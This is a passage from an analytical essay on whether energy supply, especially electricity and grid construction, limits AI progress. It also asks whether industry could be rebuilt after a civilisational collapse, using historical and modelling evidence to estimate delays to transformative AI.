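Most of the lost oil was also still recoverable. Wells in Kuwait and Iraq stopped because tankers could not collect the oil, and much of the output resumed when the tankers returned. Iraq was pumping more in October than before the war. The IEA expects world supply to rise by 6.6 mb/d in 2027. Reopening a shipping lane does not reverse depletion, although new wells and shale can offset it for a while.

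People behaved differently because they expected the shortage to end. In early October, North Sea crude for prompt delivery cost $136 a barrel, while Brent futures, for delivery in later months, peaked that month at a little over $117. The IMF's forecast assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027 and that shipping will be broadly back to normal by October of that year. A company that shares this view has no reason to cancel a data centre it expects to use into the 2030s. It might even speed up construction while builders are short of work.

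If the same company believed that oil supplies would shrink every year and that nothing would replace them, it would have to ask who could still pay for its services in ten years. Its lenders would ask the same question, and they would charge more for long loans to any business that relied on growth. The events of 2026 are little guide to how they would answer, because hardly anyone had to consider the question.

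## Whether energy supply limits AI progress

AI companies kept building through the oil shock of 2026 partly because their computers run on electricity, and very little of the world's electricity comes from oil. The companies depend on oil indirectly, through the mines, trucks and chemical plants that supply them, but so far they have had much more trouble getting electricity than getting anything made from oil.

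### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres, including those not built for AI, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built for AI grew by 50%. The IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, and raised this to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

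Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Total use that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh for 2030, which would put data centres' share at 3%. They would account for about a tenth of the growth in electricity use between 2025 and 2030.

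Forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used about 5% in 2025.

AI's electricity demand is unusually concentrated at single sites. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation. Its capacity of about 946 megawatts, nearly one gigawatt (GW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW, and it would reach about 50 GW if companies finished them all.

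### Comparing data centres with oil

The world used about 105 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. At roughly 1.5 megawatt-hours of heat a barrel, that is about 57,000 TWh a year, more than a hundred times as much energy as data centres used. If oil output fell by 3%, the world would lose about 1,700 TWh in the first year, well above what all data centres are projected to use in 2030.

These figures compare only amounts of energy, and a unit of oil is not interchangeable with a unit of electricity. An oil-fired power station wastes about 60% of the heat, so generating the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would take around 2.2 mb/d of oil. Electricity meets only about a quarter of the world's energy needs, according to *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026). Transport, heating and industry still rely mainly on burning fuel.

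A quick and successful move from oil to electricity would temporarily make it harder to power AI. In the IEA's Additional Response Case, electric vehicles displace 11 mb/d of oil in 2035. That oil contains about 6,000 TWh of energy, and the vehicles would need about 2,000 TWh of electricity to replace it. This is twice what data centres are projected to use in 2030, and the chargers would compete with data centres for many of the same transformers and power lines.

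### What AI needs oil for

Building data centres requires diesel to mine copper, deliver concrete and lift steel. Companies invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, about half a per cent of world output. If this spending used as much oil per dollar as the world economy does on average, it would account for about 0.5 mb/d. The real figure is probably lower, since much of the money pays for chips, which are expensive but light. The world spends 2% to 3% of its output on oil, so on the same assumption, doubling the oil price would add 2% to 3% to the cost of a data centre.

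Most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. If these generators supplied the full load of every data centre in the world, about 120 GW, for 50 hours a year, they would burn around 10 million barrels. The world uses that much oil in less than two and a half hours. But running the generators all year would take nearly 5 mb/d, so they could not make up for a grid that keeps failing.

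AI companies could outbid most other users for the oil they need, as chipmakers did for helium in 2026. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on producing oil and gas. But the IEA judges that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone. The growth of data centres now depends on capital markets, which makes it more vulnerable to a slump than it was in 2025.

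### What is slowing construction

The worst delays are in connecting to the grid. A large data centre needs a substation and often new high-voltage lines, and the builders need permission from everyone whose land the lines cross. In European hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin, a connection can take seven to ten years, while the data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to Entrepreneur UK's *The AI Power Problem*. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power stations, batteries and large consumers are waiting for connections. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) adds that the IEA thinks annual spending on grids must rise by about half from $400 billion.

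The queues for grid connections exaggerate real demand, because many of the proposed data centres will never be built. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The power needed for planned data centres also exceeds peak demand in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland. Some governments have changed the rules to favour applicants with credible plans, their own power supply or a willingness to cut consumption when the grid is under strain, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026).

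Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas. In August 2026 they were planning about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres in the United States alone. But orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025, and late deliveries will hold up most of these plants. A site without a grid connection also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of such plants to be powering data centres by 2030.

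This ties AI to a fuel that can run out, though on a small scale so far. If 27 GW of gas plants ran all year at 40% efficiency, they would burn about 56 billion cubic metres of gas, a little over 1% of what the world uses in a year.

Transformers are also scarce, and their prices and waiting times have risen. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then feed equipment safely. AI makes the shortage worse because its computers are densely packed. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The load can also swing by more than half within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

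Local opposition has also grown, partly because residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The IEA's analysis does not yet show a clear link between data centres and higher bills, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share of the costs can lower other customers' bills, but bills may rise if the grid needs expensive upgrades that all customers pay for. An official moratorium can delay a project no matter how much its owner is willing to pay.

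Energy supply could become a much tighter limit on AI progress in an energy descent, because high prices alone would not make AI companies use less electricity. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. At six cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $4.7 billion a year. If the owner spread the $200 billion over five years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about a tenth. The same increase would affect households far more, and a government facing winter shortages might well ration electricity to data centres first.

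One of the tightest bottlenecks, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, has little to do with energy. AI chips need this memory to receive data quickly enough to avoid sitting idle, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Factories are also short of equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. These shortages temporarily ease the pressure on the grid by limiting how many chips companies can install.

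### Slow building and depletion

Most of the present bottlenecks ease as people build more infrastructure, unlike depletion, which gets worse as people use a resource. A new turbine factory keeps making turbines, and a power line that took ten years to approve may carry electricity for fifty years.

These limits differ greatly between countries, which is the best evidence that they are limits on building. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, told Fortune (2025) after touring China that people there regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". She isn't an energy expert and was relying on what she heard in meetings, but China has added power stations and power lines at a rate the United States has not matched for decades. A worldwide energy shortage would affect China too, because it imports much of its oil and gas.

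Slow building can still stop growth for years. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports warnings that construction of American data centres could halt by 2030. The "10x" appears to compare growth rates rather than the amounts of power needed and available. Since 2000, data centres' demand has grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, according to the insurance broker Howden. The date is plausible. Data centres use 5% of the grid's capacity, so 19% growth takes up about another 1% of capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, by about 2030 data centres would need all the capacity the grid added each year.

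The grid grew slowly partly because American electricity demand hardly rose for most of that time. Birol expects the world to add 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the past ten. The IEA forecasts another 120 GW for data centres by 2030.

Still, in a long energy decline, limits on building would be harder to separate from depletion, because turbine factories and copper mines use fuel and their customers need credit. If a society had to devote most of its engineering effort to keeping existing power stations running, bottlenecks that would normally clear in five years might last for decades.

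### Whether power allows training to keep growing

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) is the most detailed public analysis of power and AI training. It starts from the amount of computing used to train the largest models, which had been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications). Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment.

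Epoch AI then worked out how much more power the 2030 run would need:

| | Effect on power, compared with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| More computing | 5,000 times more |
| More efficient chips | 4 times less |
| Calculating with shorter, less precise numbers | 2 times less |
| Training for longer | 3 times less |
| Combined | about 200 times more, or 6 GW |

Drawing 6 GW for a year would use 53 TWh, less than 0.2% of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030. Supplying that much power to one company at one time is the hard part. Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the largest training run might have to be split between sites.

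Epoch AI estimated how much power a company could get across several sites by assuming that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 GW. These assumptions are uncertain, so the full range is 2 to 45 GW. Epoch AI concluded that the run was probably feasible, and that power was likely to become a limit before chip supply. A company that wanted more power could pay for new gas or solar plants if it planned three to five years ahead.

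A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, raised the estimate of how much power the largest training runs would need. Epoch AI found that their demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year and now exceeded 100 MW. It expects them to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, and thinks AI could need over 100 GW worldwide when experiments and serving users are included. The study projects demand but doesn't model in detail whether supply could meet it. According to S&P Global, EPRI considers gigawatt-scale runs likely by 2028 but is less certain about growth after that. Epoch AI has since become more confident about supply. Its *AI energy use* page lists an article it published in December 2025 with the subtitle "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

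Meeting AI's demand for electricity looks harder in the 2030s. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035, when they would need more electricity than all American customers buy today. But the 5 GW figure looks too low. By Epoch AI's later count, AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If half of that was American, reaching 50 GW in 2030 would take a little over threefold growth, and the same growth over the next five years would give about 170 GW in 2035.

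Even the smaller figure, 170 GW, would equal more than a third of the electricity Americans buy now if it ran at full load. That supports Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department and argues that companies need to invest much more in power infrastructure now if they want AI to keep growing in the 2030s.

### What better chips and algorithms could do with the same power

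If AI's power supply stopped growing, companies could still get more computing from each unit of energy, although chips can't become more efficient forever. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. According to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the efficiency of leading supercomputers as a whole has improved by about 34% a year.

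Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result, but by how much is far less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which means the yearly gain could be as high as about fivefold or less than twofold.

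Much of that progress may also have depended on growing computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements in small experiments and found that most added little. The largest gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs increases with the amount of computing used. If companies couldn't train larger models, they might get less from new algorithms too.

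The IEA reports a much faster improvement, with the energy used per AI task falling at least tenfold a year. This figure measures the energy used to run finished models on similar tasks, so it isn't comparable with the training estimates. At that rate, a fixed power supply could serve many more simple requests each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or having an AI agent work through a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and people increasingly want AI for such tasks.

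Suppose the power available for training stopped growing today, but companies could still replace old chips with new ones. We can measure progress in effective compute, the amount of computing today's algorithms would need to get the same result. In the middle case, chips become 30% more efficient each year, and better algorithms halve the computing needed every 8 months. Over five years, chips improve 3.7-fold and algorithms about 180-fold, so effective compute grows about 670-fold. If power had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, effective compute would have grown by another factor of 52, to about 35,000-fold. With fixed power, reaching 35,000-fold takes eight years instead of five.

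| Algorithms halve the computing needed | Yearly gain in chip efficiency | Growth in effective compute after five years of fixed power | Years of fixed power to match five years of growing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 months | 40% | 22,000 times | 7 |
| Every 8 months | 30% | 670 times | 8 |
| Every 14 months | 26% | 62 times | 10 |
| Every 8 months, slowing to 16 once power is fixed | 30% | 50 times | 13 |
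| Every 8 months, stopping once power is fixed | 30% | 3.7 times | 40 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms and would have to share a fixed amount of it. The last row is very pessimistic, since people improved algorithms long before they had gigawatt data centres. The table treats chips and algorithms as independent, leaves out longer training runs, and can't show how much more capable the resulting models would be. On these assumptions, if power stopped growing, AI progress would slow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, unless algorithms stopped improving as well.

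Companies could also make some one-off savings. Processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, and cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. Engineers can't eliminate that other use, but even if they did, the same supply would run only two and a half times as many processors. Companies could also shift some power from serving customers to training. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI's power, so a company that dropped the other two might triple its training but would then have no income from its models.

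A slow fall in AI's power supply would be only slightly worse than a halt in its growth. If the supply fell by 3% a year, it would be 14% smaller after five years. A single year's 30% improvement in chips' energy efficiency would make up for more than eight years of that decline. A sudden cut would do more harm, especially if blackouts interrupted training or damaged equipment.

All of this depends on new chips. With a fixed power supply, a company can get more efficient hardware only by replacing working chips with better ones. If a decline closed the chip factories but left data centres with plenty of power, hardware would stop improving and the existing computers would eventually wear out.

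## Whether industry could be rebuilt after a collapse

Once the last computers wore out, AI development would stop until somebody rebuilt the industries that make computers. No industrial society is known to have collapsed and recovered. The best-documented large-scale loss of technical capacity is that of the western Roman Empire, whose last emperor was deposed in 476.

### What western Europe lost after Rome

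Roman industry depended on large markets and cheap, safe transport. Potters in a few districts supplied tableware to customers hundreds of miles away, and Rome still has a hill made of the remains of some 50 million oil jars. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people lost good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins when this trade broke down. The decline was worst in Britain, where potters stopped using the wheel early in the fifth century and did not take it up again for almost 300 years. A potter's wheel is easy to build and understand, so they most likely gave it up because too few customers remained within reach to keep a full-time potter in business.

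Metalworkers left a more precise record. They heated lead ore to about 1,200°C to extract the silver in it, and the wind carried some of the lead to Greenland, where each year's snow buried it. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports about twelve measurements from an ice core for every year of the Roman era, whereas earlier researchers had relied on 18 samples for nineteen centuries. Emissions stayed high until the 160s, when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire. They then plunged, which indicates that silver mining collapsed three centuries before the western empire did. Emissions were lowest during the political crisis and second plague of the third century, and had no major recovery until about 750.

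Lead is a narrow measure of industry because it tracks silver mining. Around 300 the empire switched mainly to gold and copper coins, so it needed less new silver. The ice core is also up to five times as sensitive to mines in parts of Germany as to those in southern Spain, so the record partly reflects where people mined.

Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, used peat from 19 European sites instead. Because lead from different ore deposits contains different proportions of isotopes (atoms of slightly different weight), they could compare the peat with about 7,000 ore samples and use the number of matches as a rough index of mining. The index halved between the early and late Roman periods, fell by another third to 42 in 500–1000, and rose to 91 in 1000–1300. Delile and colleagues describe a gradual decline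 in which mining continued on a smaller scale, mostly in the same districts. McConnell and colleagues saw an abrupt drop, but the peat index can't settle the disagreement because each of its periods lasts centuries.

More finely dated records show lead pollution returning to early Roman levels around 1200, more than a thousand years after the Antonine plague. The Black Death of the fourteenth century also killed a large share of Europeans, but lead emissions were rising again by the middle of the fifteenth. Europe took nearly six centuries to begin a strong recovery from the Antonine plague but about one century to begin recovering from the Black Death, probably because far more of Europe's towns, trade routes and governments survived the Black Death.

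Historians dispute whether the early Middle Ages were a technological dark age. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) encouraged scholars to see a transformation instead of a fall, and Ward-Perkins wrote partly against that view. There is evidence for both positions because some technologies declined while others spread. Pottery and mining shrank, but farmers in northern Europe took up the heavy plough, the padded horse collar and nailed horseshoes. Landowners also built many watermills, and England had about 6,000 by 1086.

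A village could make and use all of these with local skills and materials. The trades that shrank most had served distant customers, as nearly all modern industry does. Medieval Europeans could also learn from scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad, who preserved ancient science and added to it. The survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbours.

### How much coal a second industrial revolution would need

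Roman smelters burned wood and charcoal, but Britain industrialised on coal. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell asked whether survivors could industrialise again now that people have burned the most accessible fossil fuels. Dartnell, an astrobiologist who also wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult" (quoted in Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*).

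The outlook is better for coal than for oil. Dartnell said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that the easily accessible oil has gone, but that China and Russia still have a lot of coal near the surface. Survivors would not need much coal to get started. Britain mined only about 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, and by the end of that period it had railways, ironworks and steam-powered cotton mills. The world now mines that much in about three months. The location of the coal matters more than the quantity, because people in Spain could not get coal from Siberia if they had lost their ships and railways.

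The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people would probably recover even from a very severe catastrophe. But in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he warns that a collapse would be harder to reverse if people had already burned all the accessible coal. This is a reason to leave surface coal in the ground even for someone who isn't worried about the climate.

Without coal, survivors might also miss the chance to learn from crude early engines. The first steam engines wasted about 99% of their fuel's heat and were economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Dartnell doubts that a society without cheap coal would get to test such wasteful prototypes, or learn enough from them to build an internal combustion engine. Survivors who still had a good textbook or a working water turbine could skip those prototypes, so his argument is strongest if they have lost the knowledge as well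 as the coal.

### Heat, steel, fertiliser and transport

Making iron, glass and cement requires temperatures of around 1,500°C. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but it is hard to match the heat of a blast furnace this way. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* quotes Dartnell's conclusion that there are "few good options but to burn stuff". He is probably right about the first stages of rebuilding, but a society with a dam and generators could heat its furnaces with electric arcs, as companies with access to hydropower were doing by the early 1900s.

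Charcoal is the obvious fuel for making iron. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, summarises Dartnell's main example, Brazil, where blast furnaces run on charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. But demand can outgrow the wood supply. When Brazil's steelmakers ran short of plantation wood, they turned to native forests, as Arsenault (2015) reported in *How can Brazil’s steel industry reduce its emissions?*. The industry's carbon dioxide emissions doubled from 91 million tonnes in 2000 to 182 million in 2007.

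Replacing the coal in all the world's blast furnaces with charcoal would take roughly 180 million hectares of eucalyptus plantation, an area almost as large as Mexico. A good plantation yields about 5 tonnes of charcoal per hectare a year, and a modern furnace needs about 0.7 tonnes to make a tonne of iron, of which the world produces about 1.3 billion tonnes a year. If only a tenth of today's population survived and made 100 kilograms of iron per person each year, a little under half of today's steel output per person, they would need about 11 million hectares, the size of Bulgaria. In a cold climate, where trees grow more slowly, they might need several times as much.

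Survivors could get most of their metal from ruins. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dartnell pointed out that even badly corroded steel is in effect a very rich ore, which people could smelt much as their ancestors did. The world has roughly 4 tonnes of steel in use per person. If nine people in ten died, each survivor would have about 40 tonnes, enough for 200 years at 100 kilograms a year even if half of it could not be recovered. Concrete is much less useful as salvage, because old concrete is just lumps of rock and making new cement takes a lot of heat.

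Melting scrap takes about 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne. The world's hydroelectric dams generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. If survivors kept only a tenth of them running, less than a tenth of the electricity from those dams would melt 80 million tonnes of scrap, or 100 kilograms per survivor. The difficulty would be maintaining the dams and power lines. Smaller sources are easier to build but produce little. Engineers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, while the average American's way of life takes about 90,000.

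Survivors could manage without manufactured nitrogen fertiliser at first. Factories now make it mostly from natural gas, and about half the world's people depend on it for food. But farmers fed 1.6 billion people in 1900 with hardly any of it, so 800 million survivors with plenty of land could rely on manure and crop rotation. Later they could make ammonia for fertiliser from water and air, using about 10 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. They could get potassium from wood ash.

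Phosphorus is harder to replace, because much of what farmers apply washes into rivers and lakes. Survivors could treat crushed bones with sulphuric acid, which makes the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so the acid would have to come from pyrite (fool's gold), a common mineral. The process takes some skill in chemistry, but the ingredients are widespread.

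Survivors would have salvaged vehicles but very little fuel. Driving one car 10,000 kilometres takes about 1,000 litres of ethanol. Making that much ethanol takes roughly 2.5 tonnes of maize, enough calories to feed ten people for a year. During the Second World War, many European drivers ran cars and trucks on gas from wood burners mounted on the vehicle. This leaves the maize for people to eat but uses wood that ironworks might need. Tyres are also a problem because natural rubber comes from a few tropical regions and manufacturers need sulphur to harden it. Sailing ships, draught animals and electric railways avoid most of these problems.

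Whether industry could be rebuilt using wood and renewable electricity depends largely on population. Replacing the coal that Britain mined in 1850 with wood would have required about 20 million hectares of managed woodland, nearly the area of Great Britain. Dartnell's best option is to use wood for heat alongside renewable electricity, but he thinks this would work only for a small population. He suggests trying it in Scandinavia or Canada, which have forests, rivers and few people for their size.

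### Estimates of how long recovery would take

Luisa Rodriguez made the most explicit optimistic estimate in 2019–20, under Dartnell's supervision. She assumed a very bad case in which people lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate stays suitable, because it arose independently in several regions after the last ice age. The wait for industry is much harder to estimate, because the industrial revolution happened only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming began. Her best guess was that the wait would average 10,000 years if history ran again from the start. If Britain was very lucky, and industry would appear within 10,000 years in only one rerun out of ten, the average wait is about 90,000 years.

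She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go:

| Factor | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but salvaged goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and examples of old technology | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7 | 90 |

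Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her main range of about 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing the 90,000-year wait by the same numbers gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

The main range is too narrow, because it treats the wait as exactly 10,000 years. Rodriguez thought the wait could be from 500 to 30,000 years, and combining the extremes gives a range of about 6 years to 11,000 years. The result also depends heavily on the multiplier for institutions, which she called very speculative. Without it, the main range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The Roman record is a reason for caution about this multiplier, because Roman law and the Church both survived in the west while mining stayed low for more than 500 years.

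Rodriguez put the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She assumed that people would eventually rebuild industry unless a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, killed everyone first. The genus *Homo* has lasted so long that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000, so even a wait of thousands of years would add little risk. Her figure is therefore the chance that humanity would survive the wait, and the chance of rebuilding industry could be much lower. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

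Some of her readers thought she was far too pessimistic about how quickly industry could recover. One estimated that it would take about 200 years, half to reach the level of ancient Athens and half to industrialise, because most of the time in the first industrial revolution went on inventing machines that survivors would already know about. Another expected most societies to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years, using the tractors and generators left behind. But the spare parts would run out, and making a tractor is much harder than repairing one.

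Countries that industrialised late may be a better guide to how industry could be rebuilt than the whole of history. Japan was building its own battleships about forty years after its first reforms of the 1860s, because it could copy what already worked. But it also had coal, foreign teachers and imported machines, and survivors of a global collapse might have none of these.

### What could prevent recovery

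Even if the materials are available, survivors might not cooperate well enough to use them. A violent struggle over food and land could kill many of the people most inclined to read old books and rebuild. Industry can recover from violence, however. Lead emissions recorded in Greenland ice fell when wars reached the Spanish mines and rose again when peace returned, sometimes within a decade or two. But those miners could sell their silver to a state that had survived the war.

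Skills would be easier to lose than information. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimated that about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions, where paper lasts, and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war. Dartnell objects that library books explain how people do things now, with tools the reader won't have, and seldom give the steps in between. The designer Thomas Thwaites discovered how many steps there are when he tried to make a toaster from raw materials, and Long Now reports that it worked for a total of thirty seconds.

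Other skills can't be learned well from any book. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a craft survives only if there are enough pupils for a few to match or surpass the teacher. In a small population the craft can decay over generations. People on one of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. Salvage would sometimes make up for lost skill. Craftsmen took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to learn to cut an accurate metal screw, but a survivor who found one in an old lathe could use it to make many more.

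Population could cause trouble whether it shrank or grew. If survivors had something like 1.5 children per woman, as in many rich countries today, each generation would be more than a quarter smaller than the last. The decline would probably reverse as families that wanted more children came to make up most of the population, but crafts could disappear in the meantime. A population of 800 million growing at 1% a year would take about 230 years to reach 8 billion. Advanced chipmaking, which needs customers all over the world, would probably be among the last industries to return.

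The opposite danger is that population grows as fast as output. If scarce fuel and poor ores hold economic growth to 0.5% a year and the population also grows by 0.5%, average income doesn't rise and there is little to invest in new industry. Most people lived like this before 1800, and cheap coal helped Britain escape.

Historians are unsure how much coal helped Britain industrialise, because they have only one industrial revolution to study. Some think a large market was enough, and that Rome or Song China, which made a great deal of iron in the eleventh century, could have industrialised with better luck. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. If they are right, the loss of accessible coal would be much more serious, because coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines.

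### A model of repeated collapse

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled civilisation repeatedly collapsing and recovering. They wanted to know how much of the time a civilisation would be active, partly to judge how likely astronomers are to detect other civilisations. They simulated ten imagined futures 200 times each, with each run covering 1,000 years.

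The model tracks a society's technology and stock of resources. In each active year, technology rises by a fixed amount and resources fall by a fixed amount called the depletion rate. The society collapses when resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then keeps only a fraction of its technology and stays dormant for a set number of years. When it restarts, its resources return to a set share of the original stock, called the recovery fraction.

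The future called "Living with the Land" shows how this works. The society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years and restarts with 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, which lasts 24 years. Without random variation, it is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, almost exactly the 38% that Blanco and colleagues report. The same arithmetic shows what happens when one number changes:

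| Change | Share of 1,000 years active |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Dormant period of 50 years instead of 100 | 48% |
| Half the depletion rate | 62% |
| Recovery fraction of 80% instead of 10% | 70% |

Across the ten futures, societies are active for between 38% and 100% of the time. Seven collapse in every run. Two never collapse, because the researchers set both depletion and the risk of disaster to zero. The recovery fraction and the depletion rate usually make the most difference, except in a future where random disasters cause most of the collapses. Small changes near a threshold can have large effects. The researchers therefore argue for using resources more slowly and preserving what survivors would need, for example in seed vaults and collections of practical knowledge.

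The numbers are assumptions, though. The researchers write that the values for collapse and recovery "are not based on empirical observation", and they chose them to suit each scenario, supposing for instance that a dictatorship keeps 50% to 70% of its technology through a collapse. Their ranking of which factors matter most also depends on how widely they varied each number. They tried depletion rates from 0.1 to 2.5 and recovery fractions from 10% to 80%, and narrower ranges would have produced smaller effects. In the model, resources never renew while a society is active, so it leaves out sunlight and growing forests.

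We also can't use the model to judge whether a society would recover, because every society in it restarts automatically when its dormant period ends. The model then counts a society as active whenever it has resources to use, even if it has little technology. In "Living with the Land", each collapse destroys 80% of the society's technology, and 24 years is too short to rebuild much of it. From about the year 500 onwards, its technology never exceeds a fifth of the starting level.

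## How a setback would change the date of transformative AI

A society that lost its banks but kept its laboratories would probably still reach transformative AI, only later, while one that lost its industry might take centuries. The delay depends on how much progress slows and for how long, and a simple calculation can combine the two.

### Counting the delay

Let r(t) be the pace of AI progress in year t, as a fraction of what it would have been without the setback. Then:

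delay = ∫ (1 − r(t)) dt

If r is a year's progress as a fraction of a normal year's, that year adds 1 − r years to the delay. A year at half pace adds six months, and a year with no progress adds twelve. If people lose skills or equipment, r is negative, and a single year can add several years. If progress is faster than normal for a while, perhaps because engineers are repeating earlier work, r is above 1 and the delay shrinks.

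A ten-year depression at half the normal pace of progress (r = 0.5) would delay transformative AI by 10 × 0.5, or five years. Half pace is only an illustration, and the 1930s could support a higher figure. American total factor productivity grew slightly faster in that decade than in the 1920s, which would put r just above 1. But *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. That fall would put r at about 0.6 in the worst years.

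The delay also depends on how close transformative AI is when the depression begins. If it is three years away at the normal pace, the remaining work takes six years at half pace, so the delay is three years instead of five. If the depression begins after transformative AI arrives, there is no delay.

In a global collapse, r would be negative at first. Suppose that over ten years people lose chipmaking skills and factories that took 75 years to build. A century passes without industry. Survivors then rebuild at one and a half times the original pace, because they know what is possible:

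| | Length | r | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 10 years | −7.5 | 85 years |
| No industry | 100 years | 0 | 100 years |
| Rebuilding | 50 years | 1.5 | −25 years |
| Total | 160 years | | 160 years |

The total is the time society takes to get back to where it started. Most of it is the wait for industry to return, which is also the least certain figure. If that wait were 3,700 years, the top of Rodriguez's main range, the other rows would hardly affect the total.

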